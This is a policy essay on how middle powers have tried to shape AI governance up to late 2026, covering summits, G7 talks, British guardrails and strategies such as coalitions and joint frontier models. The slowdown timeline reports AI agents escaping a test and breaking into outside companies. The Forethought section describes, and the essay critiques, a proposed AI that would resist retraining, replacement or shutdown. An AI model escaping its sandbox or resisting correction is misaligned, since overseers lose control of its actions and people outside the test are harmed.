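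Developers at New Delhi promised to share aggregate data on how people use their models and to test them in more languages. The added testing has some value for safety, because the safety institutes had found safeguards somewhat weaker outside English, but these promises were smaller than those at Seoul. India did influence the agenda, and its success suggests that a host can get both leading states to sign if it asks for little that either opposes.

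### The lunch at Évian

AI had become a more urgent subject by the time France hosted the G7 leaders at Évian in June 2026. Five days before the leaders' lunch with AI executives, the American export order had taken Anthropic's best models offline. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said before the summit that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*).

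At the lunch on 17 June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* describes the discussion, citing anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC. Amodei suggested that members cooperate on structured access to frontier models, on a chip trade that excluded China, and on the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Carney agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. Altman proposed an international forum that would set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks.

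Although Carney agreed, Canada still wanted to depend less on the Americans. Earlier that month, his government had announced a plan to help middle powers build an alternative to the largest AI companies. A country can accept its patron's leadership and still improve its fallback options, and a sudden loss of access gives it more reason to do both.

The lunch produced no binding commitments. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online, but that none mentioned the Hiroshima process. Ministers had updated the process's reporting system for AI developers only the month before. The leaders did ask officials to assess the effects of frontier AI, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

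Much of the discussion was about regaining access to the American models. The governments considered a scheme for "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies. The partners would use restricted models to strengthen their cyber defences, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto notes that President Macron expected progress on wider access within weeks. Such a scheme would help allies, but the United States would still decide who counted as trusted.

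The G7's digital ministers returned to the subject at an online meeting on 20 October, four months after the Évian summit. 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, reports that the meeting produced a chair's statement on the security of frontier AI, with a high-level expert group as one option for further work. Governments often use a chair's statement when they do not want to negotiate a joint text. An expert group could still become useful, as the Swedish seismologists' group did over twenty years.

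### Influence on China

Most middle powers have no alliance with China to use as leverage, and at the summits they mainly offered it recognition. Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit despite objections from some British politicians, and China accepted a description of catastrophic risk that it had not written. Britain and China held their first official dialogue on AI in 2025.

In February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, Chinese research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Those institutes probably influenced its form. But the association may not have changed how Chinese companies test their models, and China had been regulating AI services for its own reasons since before the Bletchley summit.

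Tanner and colleagues summarise a private meeting of officials and experts in July 2026 without naming the speakers. Participants said that Chinese AI law uses the International AI Safety Report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk, and that these categories were driving work in China to track such risks. If so, a report that Britain helped to start has affected how a leading AI state classifies the dangers. However, the categories are broad enough that Chinese officials might have arrived at them independently. Chinese experts also contributed to the report, so Chinese thinking may also have influenced the categories.

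China has also been building its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, with Shanghai as its tentative headquarters. China presents it as a way for countries to develop their own AI capabilities, rather than an exclusive club. No Western country signed, and few African ones did. Some participants in the July meeting thought it was more for show than for making clear commitments, and noted that Chinese companies had done more for other countries by releasing open models.

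A middle power could try to play this organisation off against Pax Silica, since both are looking for members. On 24 November the Chinese official newspaper Science and Technology Daily criticised a new declaration by the United States and nine other Pax Silica participants in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The rivalry gives uncommitted countries some bargaining power, but so far they seem to have used it to seek access, investment and training. None is known to have made its membership of either body depend on safety tests.

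The United Nations process includes both leading AI states and all other member states. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a forty-member scientific panel, with the United States voting against. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, which was open to all 193 member states. The United States sent a working-level delegation, whose speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth.

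Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank building up their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests that most smaller states see building capacity as more urgent than pressing the United States and China for caution. The panel's co-chairs decided against making policy recommendations, to protect the panel's scientific role. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

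### Could a middle power vouch for one rival to the other?

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would worry that the other was cheating. Ha-Chi Tran, of the London School of Economics, sees an opening here for states with strong technical skills. *Brokerage in the Black Box* builds the argument in stages:

1. Nobody, including the developer, can fully explain how a large model reaches its outputs, and competition gives companies and governments further reasons for secrecy.
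2. Regulators therefore rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and disclosure. They do much the same with medicines, which they can approve after trials without knowing exactly how a drug works.
3. This moves authority towards whoever runs procedures that others trust.
4. When two great powers cannot check each other's claims, a capable state with ties to both can certify, mediate and translate between their rules.

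The value of a certificate depends heavily on whether the recipient trusts the inspectors. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 30% chance that a Chinese developer is breaking an agreed limit. Inspectors from a third country catch 80% of violations and wrongly accuse 5% of compliant developers. If they report no violation, the American estimate falls to about 8%. Now suppose American officials think there is a 50% chance that the inspectors would clear the developer whatever they found. A clean report then lowers the estimate only to about 21%, which may be too high to justify slowing down.

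An ally of one side would therefore have trouble doing this job. China has little reason to trust an inspector from South Korea, which hosts American troops, or from Britain, which shares intelligence with the United States. Singapore is a better candidate because it has close ties to both powers. In April 2025 it hosted a meeting at which researchers from the United States, China and other countries agreed on priorities for safety research.

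Tran's three cases are real achievements, but they fall short of certification between rivals. South Korea delayed choosing sides and obtained American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories with American equipment, though by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might withdraw the waivers. Singapore published a governance framework in 2019 that industry groups have used as a template. India used its G20 presidency in 2023 to shift discussion of AI towards development and inclusion. Singapore and India influenced the rules and language of AI policy, and South Korea protected chip sales, but none of the three inspected a frontier model for a rival government.

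Tran does not claim to have proved that a state's position in the network gives it influence, and acknowledges that three cases are only a start. An inspector would also need access to secret models and data centres, which either power could refuse. The two powers can also deal with each other directly, as they did in 2024, when President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kraus lists this agreement alongside official AI talks in Geneva, where Switzerland provided the venue but did not need to vouch for anyone.

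Open models are an easier place to begin. Singapore or Britain can test a Chinese open model without asking permission and give the results to every government, as AISI has started to do. Such tests could build a record of accuracy that an inspector would need later, though they cannot reveal what a Chinese company is training in secret.

### Burnham's four guardrails

Britain is now making the most ambitious attempt since Bletchley. In September 2026 Andy Burnham presented his country as an honest broker for a global AI agreement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. He gave the plan more substance on 30 November, when AISI published its letter. In Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called for international agreement on four guardrails:

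- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Openness:** developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- **Outside checks:** independent experts can examine how developers manage those risks.
- **Benefit:** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

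Burnham wants the G20 to sign these principles as a "Manchester Compact" at its November 2027 summit. AISI is due to publish proposed standards for discussion before this month's G20 summit in Miami. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Few governments could reproduce that expertise, since even the American institute receives only about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The offer would enable more governments to judge developers' claims and might give them a reason to support Britain's standards, but it would not give them access to models that developers had withheld.

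The guardrails on openness and outside checks overlap with existing rules in California and the EU. For American developers that follow both, the Compact would add most if it covered models that companies use internally, before they go on sale. It could add more in countries without such laws. The guardrail on control is the most important and the least precise, so every government could sign it while disagreeing about how much human supervision it requires. None of the four guardrails limits the pace of development.

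The American position was already discouraging before Burnham set out the four guardrails. In September, before G20 officials met in North Carolina, the White House said it would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and safety. That month President Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Agreed technical standards would not necessarily need a new body, which may be why Britain is starting with them.

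Britain also has an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect. News of it came with Burnham's first speech to the United Nations, in September (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). An American administration that disliked the Compact could slow that partnership. Snyder's account of alliances suggests that Britain would soften its standards rather than take that risk.

China has given no detailed public reply either. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes a plan that has to reconcile American reservations with Chinese ambitions and resolve disagreements inside the British government. Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown did in 2009, when Britain last chaired the G20 and rich countries agreed to strengthen financial regulation. But the countries Brown brought together had just been through a banking crisis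 and mostly wanted the same thing. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block the Compact. A smaller coalition of willing countries could go ahead without them, but it would lack the two governments with the most authority over frontier developers.

Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis two days before his statement and planned to call Altman, but his office announced no commitment from any of their companies.

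Alongside Britain's efforts, France issued its own declaration on 9 November. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) affirmed a "common responsibility" to build advanced AI that is safe and widely available. Middle powers may get more from one set of standards than from two, because a developer or superpower facing competing texts can choose the less demanding one.

### Why slowing down reached the agenda in 2026

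At the start of 2025, governments were competing to sound enthusiastic about AI. By the autumn of 2026, some leading developers were discussing how to slow it down. The order of events points mostly to causes other than the middle powers' warnings, though Burnham's supporters might see the change as a sign that those warnings had worked. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces the pressure for a slowdown to a series of disclosures by the American companies themselves.

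| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals that its Mythos model can find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades |
| 2 June | Trump signs an order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause, and says that Claude writes more than 80% of its internal code |
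| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs |
| 28 July | Staff at the leading laboratories publish a statement, "Pacing the Frontier" |
| Mid-September | The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies make new commitments about a slowdown |
| 30 November | Burnham sets out the four guardrails |

More than 1,200 employees signed the July statement, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate pause. They argued that no company can safely slow down while its rivals continue. Nolan connects the statement to the Hugging Face breach a week earlier. Altman said that OpenAI had helped write the text.

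The signatories addressed their request to the United States, not to Britain or the G7. They were reacting to events inside their own companies, so they might well have made the request without the summits. It is harder to imagine more than a thousand of them signing without the disclosures.

Events in America also better explain the September commitments. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses them alongside the state of the technology and the danger to humanity. Companies had commercial reasons as well. If a slowdown is coming, the leading developers would rather help design it than have it imposed on them, and common rules would stop a rival from overtaking whoever slowed first.

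The White House had been holding back or staging the release of some models since June, and American voters were increasingly worried about AI. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration that wanted other countries to follow its lead while it was divided at home. Allies tend to do best when their patron is divided, so this may be a good time for Britain to make requests of Washington. So far, though, the evidence shows that American officials were already arguing among themselves, not that an ally had changed any of their minds.

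Talks between the United States and China are another possible cause. By mid-September, fear of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for a coming meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two governments did not need a middle power to start talking. If they reached an agreement, other countries might have as little room to object as Helmut Kohl had in 1987.

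### What middle powers can take credit for

Middle powers' strongest claim to credit is for the institutions that followed the first two summits. They made or led the decisions that created Britain's institute, the network of similar bodies and the International AI Safety Report. These institutions gave governments evidence that did not come only from developers, and the report may have influenced Chinese law. The Seoul commitments probably also brought some companies' frameworks forward by months.

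The evidence that the summits changed what developers do with a dangerous model is much weaker. The Seoul text described a halt to development two years before OpenAI paused its training, but the breach is a better explanation for the pause than the Seoul promise. The summits may have made such restraint easier to discuss by giving companies and officials shared terms for it. Showing that they did more would require internal records in which a company cited its Seoul promise as a reason to stop.

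Middle powers have achieved almost nothing on the pace of AI development. None of the five summits produced a limit on it, and the hosts of the third and fourth did not seek one. Britain could earn some credit if the leading states eventually want an agreement and use AISI's standards to write it. Its role would then resemble Sweden's in the test ban.

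## Strategies proposed for middle powers and how well they hold up

Several writers have proposed that middle powers either try something more forceful than summits or stop trying to influence the leading AI states. Some want a coalition that pressures both superpowers. Others want middle powers to help the United States in return for access and a say, build their own frontier model, or leave development alone and prepare for its effects at home.

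### Pressure on both superpowers

The case for pressure rests on *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which forecasts what happens if governments do not coordinate. Once AI does most AI research, the country with the best models also improves them fastest, so its lead can only grow. The paper predicts one of three outcomes: the leader gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, people lose control of the AI, or a country that is falling behind attacks the leader while it still can.

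A middle power could pick a superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". The superpower would have to develop superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a ruinous war, and then respect the sovereignty of an ally that could not resist it. If a government puts the chances of these four conditions at 60%, 70%, 80% and 80%, each assuming the earlier ones are met, the strategy has about a 27% chance of succeeding. If each chance is 95% instead, the total rises to 81%, and the government has much less reason to take risks to stop the race.

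Conjecture, a London AI company, and the campaign group ControlAI propose a treaty among middle powers instead. It would work in stages:

1. The treaty takes effect once its members account for 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, signing costs a government little.
2. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty, and imports of AI services from them.
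3. If a country outside the treaty crosses an agreed limit on AI research, all members impose heavier penalties at the same time, up to complete economic isolation.
4. In extreme cases, members claim a right to defend themselves by force.

Conjecture and ControlAI expect the superpowers to change course when staying outside leaves them worse off than joining, and when each fears that the other will join first.

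The EU and India together would roughly meet both of the plan's conditions for starting. The G7 without the United States would not, because it has only about 5% of the world's people. The plan therefore needs India or several other large developing countries, whose governments have mostly asked for more AI.

The most likely way for the plan to fail is that the United States makes one member a private offer. Leicht praises the paper's honesty about what pressure would require, but objects that the plan has no off-ramps and greatly rewards defectors. Heavy penalties for leaving might hold the group together, but they would also discourage governments from joining. Conjecture and ControlAI accept that the plan also depends on timing, since even complete isolation may not deter a superpower that thinks superintelligence is close.

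The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, argues that limits on AI development could work without worldwide membership. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. Members would move their AI chips into monitored data centres and refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders. Countries that joined would get supervised computing power, while outsiders' existing chips would wear out without replacements from members.

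But the United States and China would lead MIRI's coalition. The draft estimates that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an unenforced deal between the two countries might gain a couple of years. MIRI's argument is therefore mainly about what the superpowers and their allies could do to everyone else.

Middle powers acting without the superpowers would control many of the chip factories but few of the chips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% and China's at 15%. An embargo would slow the growth of the American stock, but developers could still use their existing chips to look for more efficient ways to train models.

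Enforcing a treaty by force raises the danger further. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XII*, another draft treaty text, treats the development of superintelligence anywhere as a threat to every member, and says self-defence may require pre-emptive action. Such a threat against a nuclear power is hard to believe unless the members are prepared for war. It could also encourage that country to hide its research or speed it up. If inspectors mistook permitted work for banned work, the members might start a war over a project that was not dangerous.

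### Help in return for access and a say

Forethought, a research group that studies how very advanced AI may change the world, recommends helping the United States. It argues that nobody knows whether the United States or China will develop superintelligence first, so the Americans need their allies' supplies and support. In return, Forethought says, allies should insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces.

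A country with no AI model of its own might still gain a great deal from access to other countries' models. AI needs factories, skilled workers and suppliers to produce most of its economic value, and most of these are outside the United States. Competition between developers may also keep prices down. If both points are right, Forethought expects much of the gain to go to countries other than the United States.

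Allies could make themselves harder to cut off by hosting data centres, investing in AI companies and adopting American models widely. Hosting may be the best offer. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), how soon a data centre gets power matters more to its returns than energy costs or tax incentives. It estimates that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. At that rate, a country that could power a one-gigawatt site a year sooner than its competitors would save the developer about $5 billion. It could ask for early access and safety test results in return.

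Leicht favours such deals too. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that American developers want partnerships with established industries to gain access to those industries' financing, data and supply chains. He wants the contracts to be with the developers, not the US government, so that the developers have a reason to lobby Washington if it tries to cut off their partners.

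Forethought adds that allies should threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead if the United States refuses them access, and be ready to do so. Forethought admits that this is well outside current politics, and the countries with the most to withhold would find it especially hard. Taiwan would be strengthening the government that claims its territory, and Japan and South Korea rely on American forces.

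Even a successful bargain could collapse once the United States has superintelligence and no longer needs help. Forethought proposes that middle powers demand that the United States build a superintelligence that refuses to crush other countries. To make the promise binding, the AI would have to keep refusing even if the United States tried to retrain it, replace it or destroy its data centres. Forethought concedes that this means permanently handing over power to AI, and that nobody could verify it by checking the training run alone. The proposal also conflicts with a basic aim of AI safety, keeping people able to correct or switch off a system that goes wrong.

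Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, instead proposes bringing allies into the American project, with the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies training frontier models together. Belfield bases this on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies pay part of the cost and get limited access, while the United States has first use of the aircraft. The partners would begin with a pilot project, increase spending if it worked, bring in the remaining frontier projects and eventually seek agreements with rivals.

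Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting its allies, who could object or leave but would probably have no vote. He argues that this arrangement would still improve safety because several governments would want evidence before a risky decision, making it harder for one leader to act alone. A project with a clear lead would also have more time for testing, and rivals would have less reason to fear a secret attack.

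Belfield compares his plan for an allied project with private and national projects on seven qualities. He ranks the allied project first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security, and last on feasibility. It looks even less feasible now. When he wrote, a frontier training run cost between $10 million and $100 million, and he thought the United States would want help paying for it as costs rose much higher. American companies have since raised hundreds of billions of dollars without money from allied governments.

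An ally's threat to leave would also weaken as the project went on, because the data centres would be in the United States and an ally that withdrew would leave behind much of what it had paid for. To avoid the exclusion that Britain suffered after the Second World War, an ally would need to get its testing rights and access written into law before it paid.

The United Arab Emirates has shown that a rich partner can get good terms. According to Chatham House, it used its capital, energy and location to obtain advanced models and become the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre venture. These gains were commercial, however. Chatham House warns that countries that align themselves with a superpower may have to accept its standards and may have few options if its priorities change.

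### A frontier model of their own

Several writers want middle powers to depend less on any such bargain. Abecassis and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio, argue that states without a frontier model must choose between depending on foreign systems and falling behind. They propose that these states pool computing power, researchers and data to build a frontier model together. They estimate that in 2028 the leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster about $20.6 billion, sums that a group could afford more easily than a single country.

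Proponents of a new AI project are optimistic about recruitment because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left those countries to work in the United States, and the project would have to persuade them to return.

Leicht (2026) estimates in *The Moonshot* that the project would cost far more, roughly $500 billion over four years. He was writing days after the June cut-off of Anthropic's models.

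| Item | Estimated cost, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Cheaper electricity, local payments and other measures to keep public support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Temporary computing power | 25 |
| Energy supply and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents to help with the research | 3 |

The estimates differ so much partly because Abecassis and colleagues price one training run and one cluster, while Leicht includes years of failed experiments and the computing power that AI agents use to help build the next model. His total is closer to what the leading companies spend, though he says his figures could be far off. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) forecasts that five American companies will spend more than $700 billion on capital investment this year, mostly in AI infrastructure.

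Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join reliably, because they value their separate relationships with the United States. Members would commit money they could not take back, to make leaving expensive. He would absorb the best teams from companies such as Mistral but not build around those companies, since none has reached the frontier. Mistral does have the backing of ASML, which led a $2 billion investment in it in September 2025, according to Fortune's *Cohere Aleph Alpha deal signals rise of AI middle powers* (2026).

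The project would need about 3 million advanced chips, nearly all of American design, so the US government could stop it by blocking exports. Leicht's "coercion shield" is a threat to withhold lithography machines and other supplies if that happens. This is more believable than a threat meant to slow American AI, because the US would only have to let chip sales continue, which Nvidia wants as well. But middle powers cannot use the threat of withholding the same machines both to protect the project and to win stricter testing in the United States.

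guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, suggests testing the coalition before spending the money. Countries would first pool their chokepoints to bargain for access to American models, and would build their own only if that failed. The post admits that the Netherlands has gained almost no leverage from ASML so far, and that the United States could pick off members of either coalition. The first attempt would at least be cheaper.

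*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) favors small coalitions whose members have complementary skills. The supply chain for optical chips, for example, links French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies. Such coalitions make it expensive to cut off any member. They are less useful for pressing the United States to change its safety policy, because American companies often belong to them.

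Brookings recommends a narrower programme, focused on AI for robots, hospitals, power grids and other systems where buyers care who is in control. Members would get access in proportion to their contributions and could not divert shared assets. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so governments could become customers of the programme without raising all the money through new taxes. The programme would make members harder to coerce, but it would give them little say over how companies such as OpenAI test their models.

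Any independent programme may also meet American resistance before it has built anything. A draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026 and discussed by Brookings, said countries signing the Pax Silica declaration could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The apparent target was China's new AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a joint European and Asian project.

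If middle powers built a frontier model, they would also enter the race they want to influence. Abecassis and colleagues expect the project to give its members more weight in negotiations, and think a responsible project could push other developers to improve by competing for researchers who care about safety. Middle powers could also offer to limit their own AI development, as Britain could offer to stop its own nuclear tests.

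The promise would be valuable only if the model were close to the frontier, and a developer that close has strong reasons to race. Governments that had spent $500 billion would not want to pause just before their first competitive model came out, much as Britain resisted a halt to nuclear tests in the 1950s. More copies of dangerous models would also give thieves more targets.

Leicht thinks safety advocates were wrong to withhold support from European models for fear of creating another competitor in the AI race. His criticism is fair for a model that lags well behind, which would hardly speed up the leaders, but it is less convincing for the project he describes, which he considers worthwhile only if it reaches the frontier. The project's members could reduce the danger by agreeing at the start on outside tests, strict security and when they would stop. Those terms would be much harder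 to add once the project had investors, staff and a launch date.

### Preparing at home instead

Leicht also makes the main case against trying to influence foreign AI development at all. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that laws, summits and threats to withhold supplies have achieved little, and will achieve less now that political leaders watch AI closely. He sees no way the United States would let another country dictate its AI policy.

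He thinks the attempts also do harm. American safety advocates have to defend themselves against accusations of importing European regulation. Advocates in middle powers lose influence when they ask a government to use its scarce leverage to benefit the whole world. They could be helping with national AI strategy, but officials suspect them of putting global aims first.

Leicht would move their money and staff to three problems at home:

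- **Misuse:** criminals may target rich countries whose defences are weak. A government that cannot control foreign models has good reason to pay for better cyber defence and other protection.
- **Lost income:** if AI replaces workers, their wages may become profits for American companies. The United States can tax and redistribute those profits, but a middle power may not be able to.
- **Conflict:** uneven access to AI could encourage wars, or lead desperate chip suppliers to try to halt development.

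The plan does not require either superpower to change course, so unlike a coalition, it cannot fail because one of them refuses. Leicht allows that stronger middle powers might influence AI development later. The plan is most likely to fail if governments prepare for ordinary job losses and cyberattacks but the most serious danger comes from a system that nobody can control.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. Strengthening hospitals and power grids would not protect a country from that danger. A government that believed this estimate would have a national interest in prevention, however small its influence. Leicht replies that nobody has had much success in persuading governments of this. That objection is about politics and does not rebut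 the argument about risk.

The trade-off between influence and resilience is also less strict than Leicht suggests. AISI's tests of foreign models found flaws that developers fixed, and gave British ministers evidence for warning businesses about cyberattacks. A government needs to know what foreign models can do before it can prepare for them. Leicht himself calls the EU Code's safety chapter "a very effective implementation tool", despite his doubts about enforcement.

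NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. It argues that because the superpowers have chosen to compete, middle powers must build international safety frameworks, and will have to work closely with Silicon Valley to do so. This is a good reason for them to try, but not evidence that they can succeed. The record so far supports Leicht on the pace of development, but less on testing and disclosure.

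### Defection, time and the use of influence

The proposals differ most in how soon they could work and in whether success would make AI safer.

| Strategy | Credibility | Who has most reason to defect | Time needed | Use for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Fair for small trade limits; poor for isolation or force | Members that rely on American protection | Probably years of negotiation | Its main purpose |
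| Support | Good while the United States needs sites and supplies | The United States, once it finds substitutes | Months for a contract; longer to build a data centre | Only if the contract includes it |
| Own model | Poor until the model exists | Members offered better access to American models | At least two years from launch | Uncertain, because members may resist limits on their own project |
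| Preparing at home | Needs no threat | Few, because each country keeps most of the benefit | Some measures can start at once | Reduces some harms, but changes little at developers |

Timing is a problem most of all for the proposal to build a shared frontier model. Leicht thinks the project might deploy a model within two years of its launch, so governments that began in January 2027 might have one in early 2029 if everything went well. He told 80,000 Hours that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost. Abecassis and colleagues were counting on five European "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced chips, by 2027. Brookings now expects the first to open around mid-2028.

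AI development is moving faster than that. In 2025 MIRI cited forecasts that AI would automate AI research between 2028 and 2033, and AISI has since told the British government that full automation has come much closer. Negotiating a treaty could take even longer than building a model, though governments can act faster in a crisis.

A contract for a data centre is the quickest strategy and fits the timetable better, but it can secure only modest commitments. A developer that needs electricity quickly may agree to early testing and incident reports. A veto over the next training run is implausible, because the developer would build somewhere else.

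Simulations offer some evidence on whether agreements would last. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about competition over AI, reported in 2024 on 43 games they had run over four years. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did doubts about their strength. The report relies on the facilitators' observations, and players do not answer to voters for the effects of a trade war, so it cannot show how much influence a real middle power would have.

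Surveys suggest that strict rules are popular in principle. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. ControlAI campaigns for such rules, so the questions warrant some caution. The Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries that year whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China.

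Neither result shows how much people would pay. If the residents of the EU, Canada and Australia split the cost of Leicht's project equally, each would pay about $240 a year for four years. American tariffs or the loss of military support could cost much more, and would hurt some members more than others. Where a government joined because a ban was popular, support for the ban might fall if exporters began to lay off workers.
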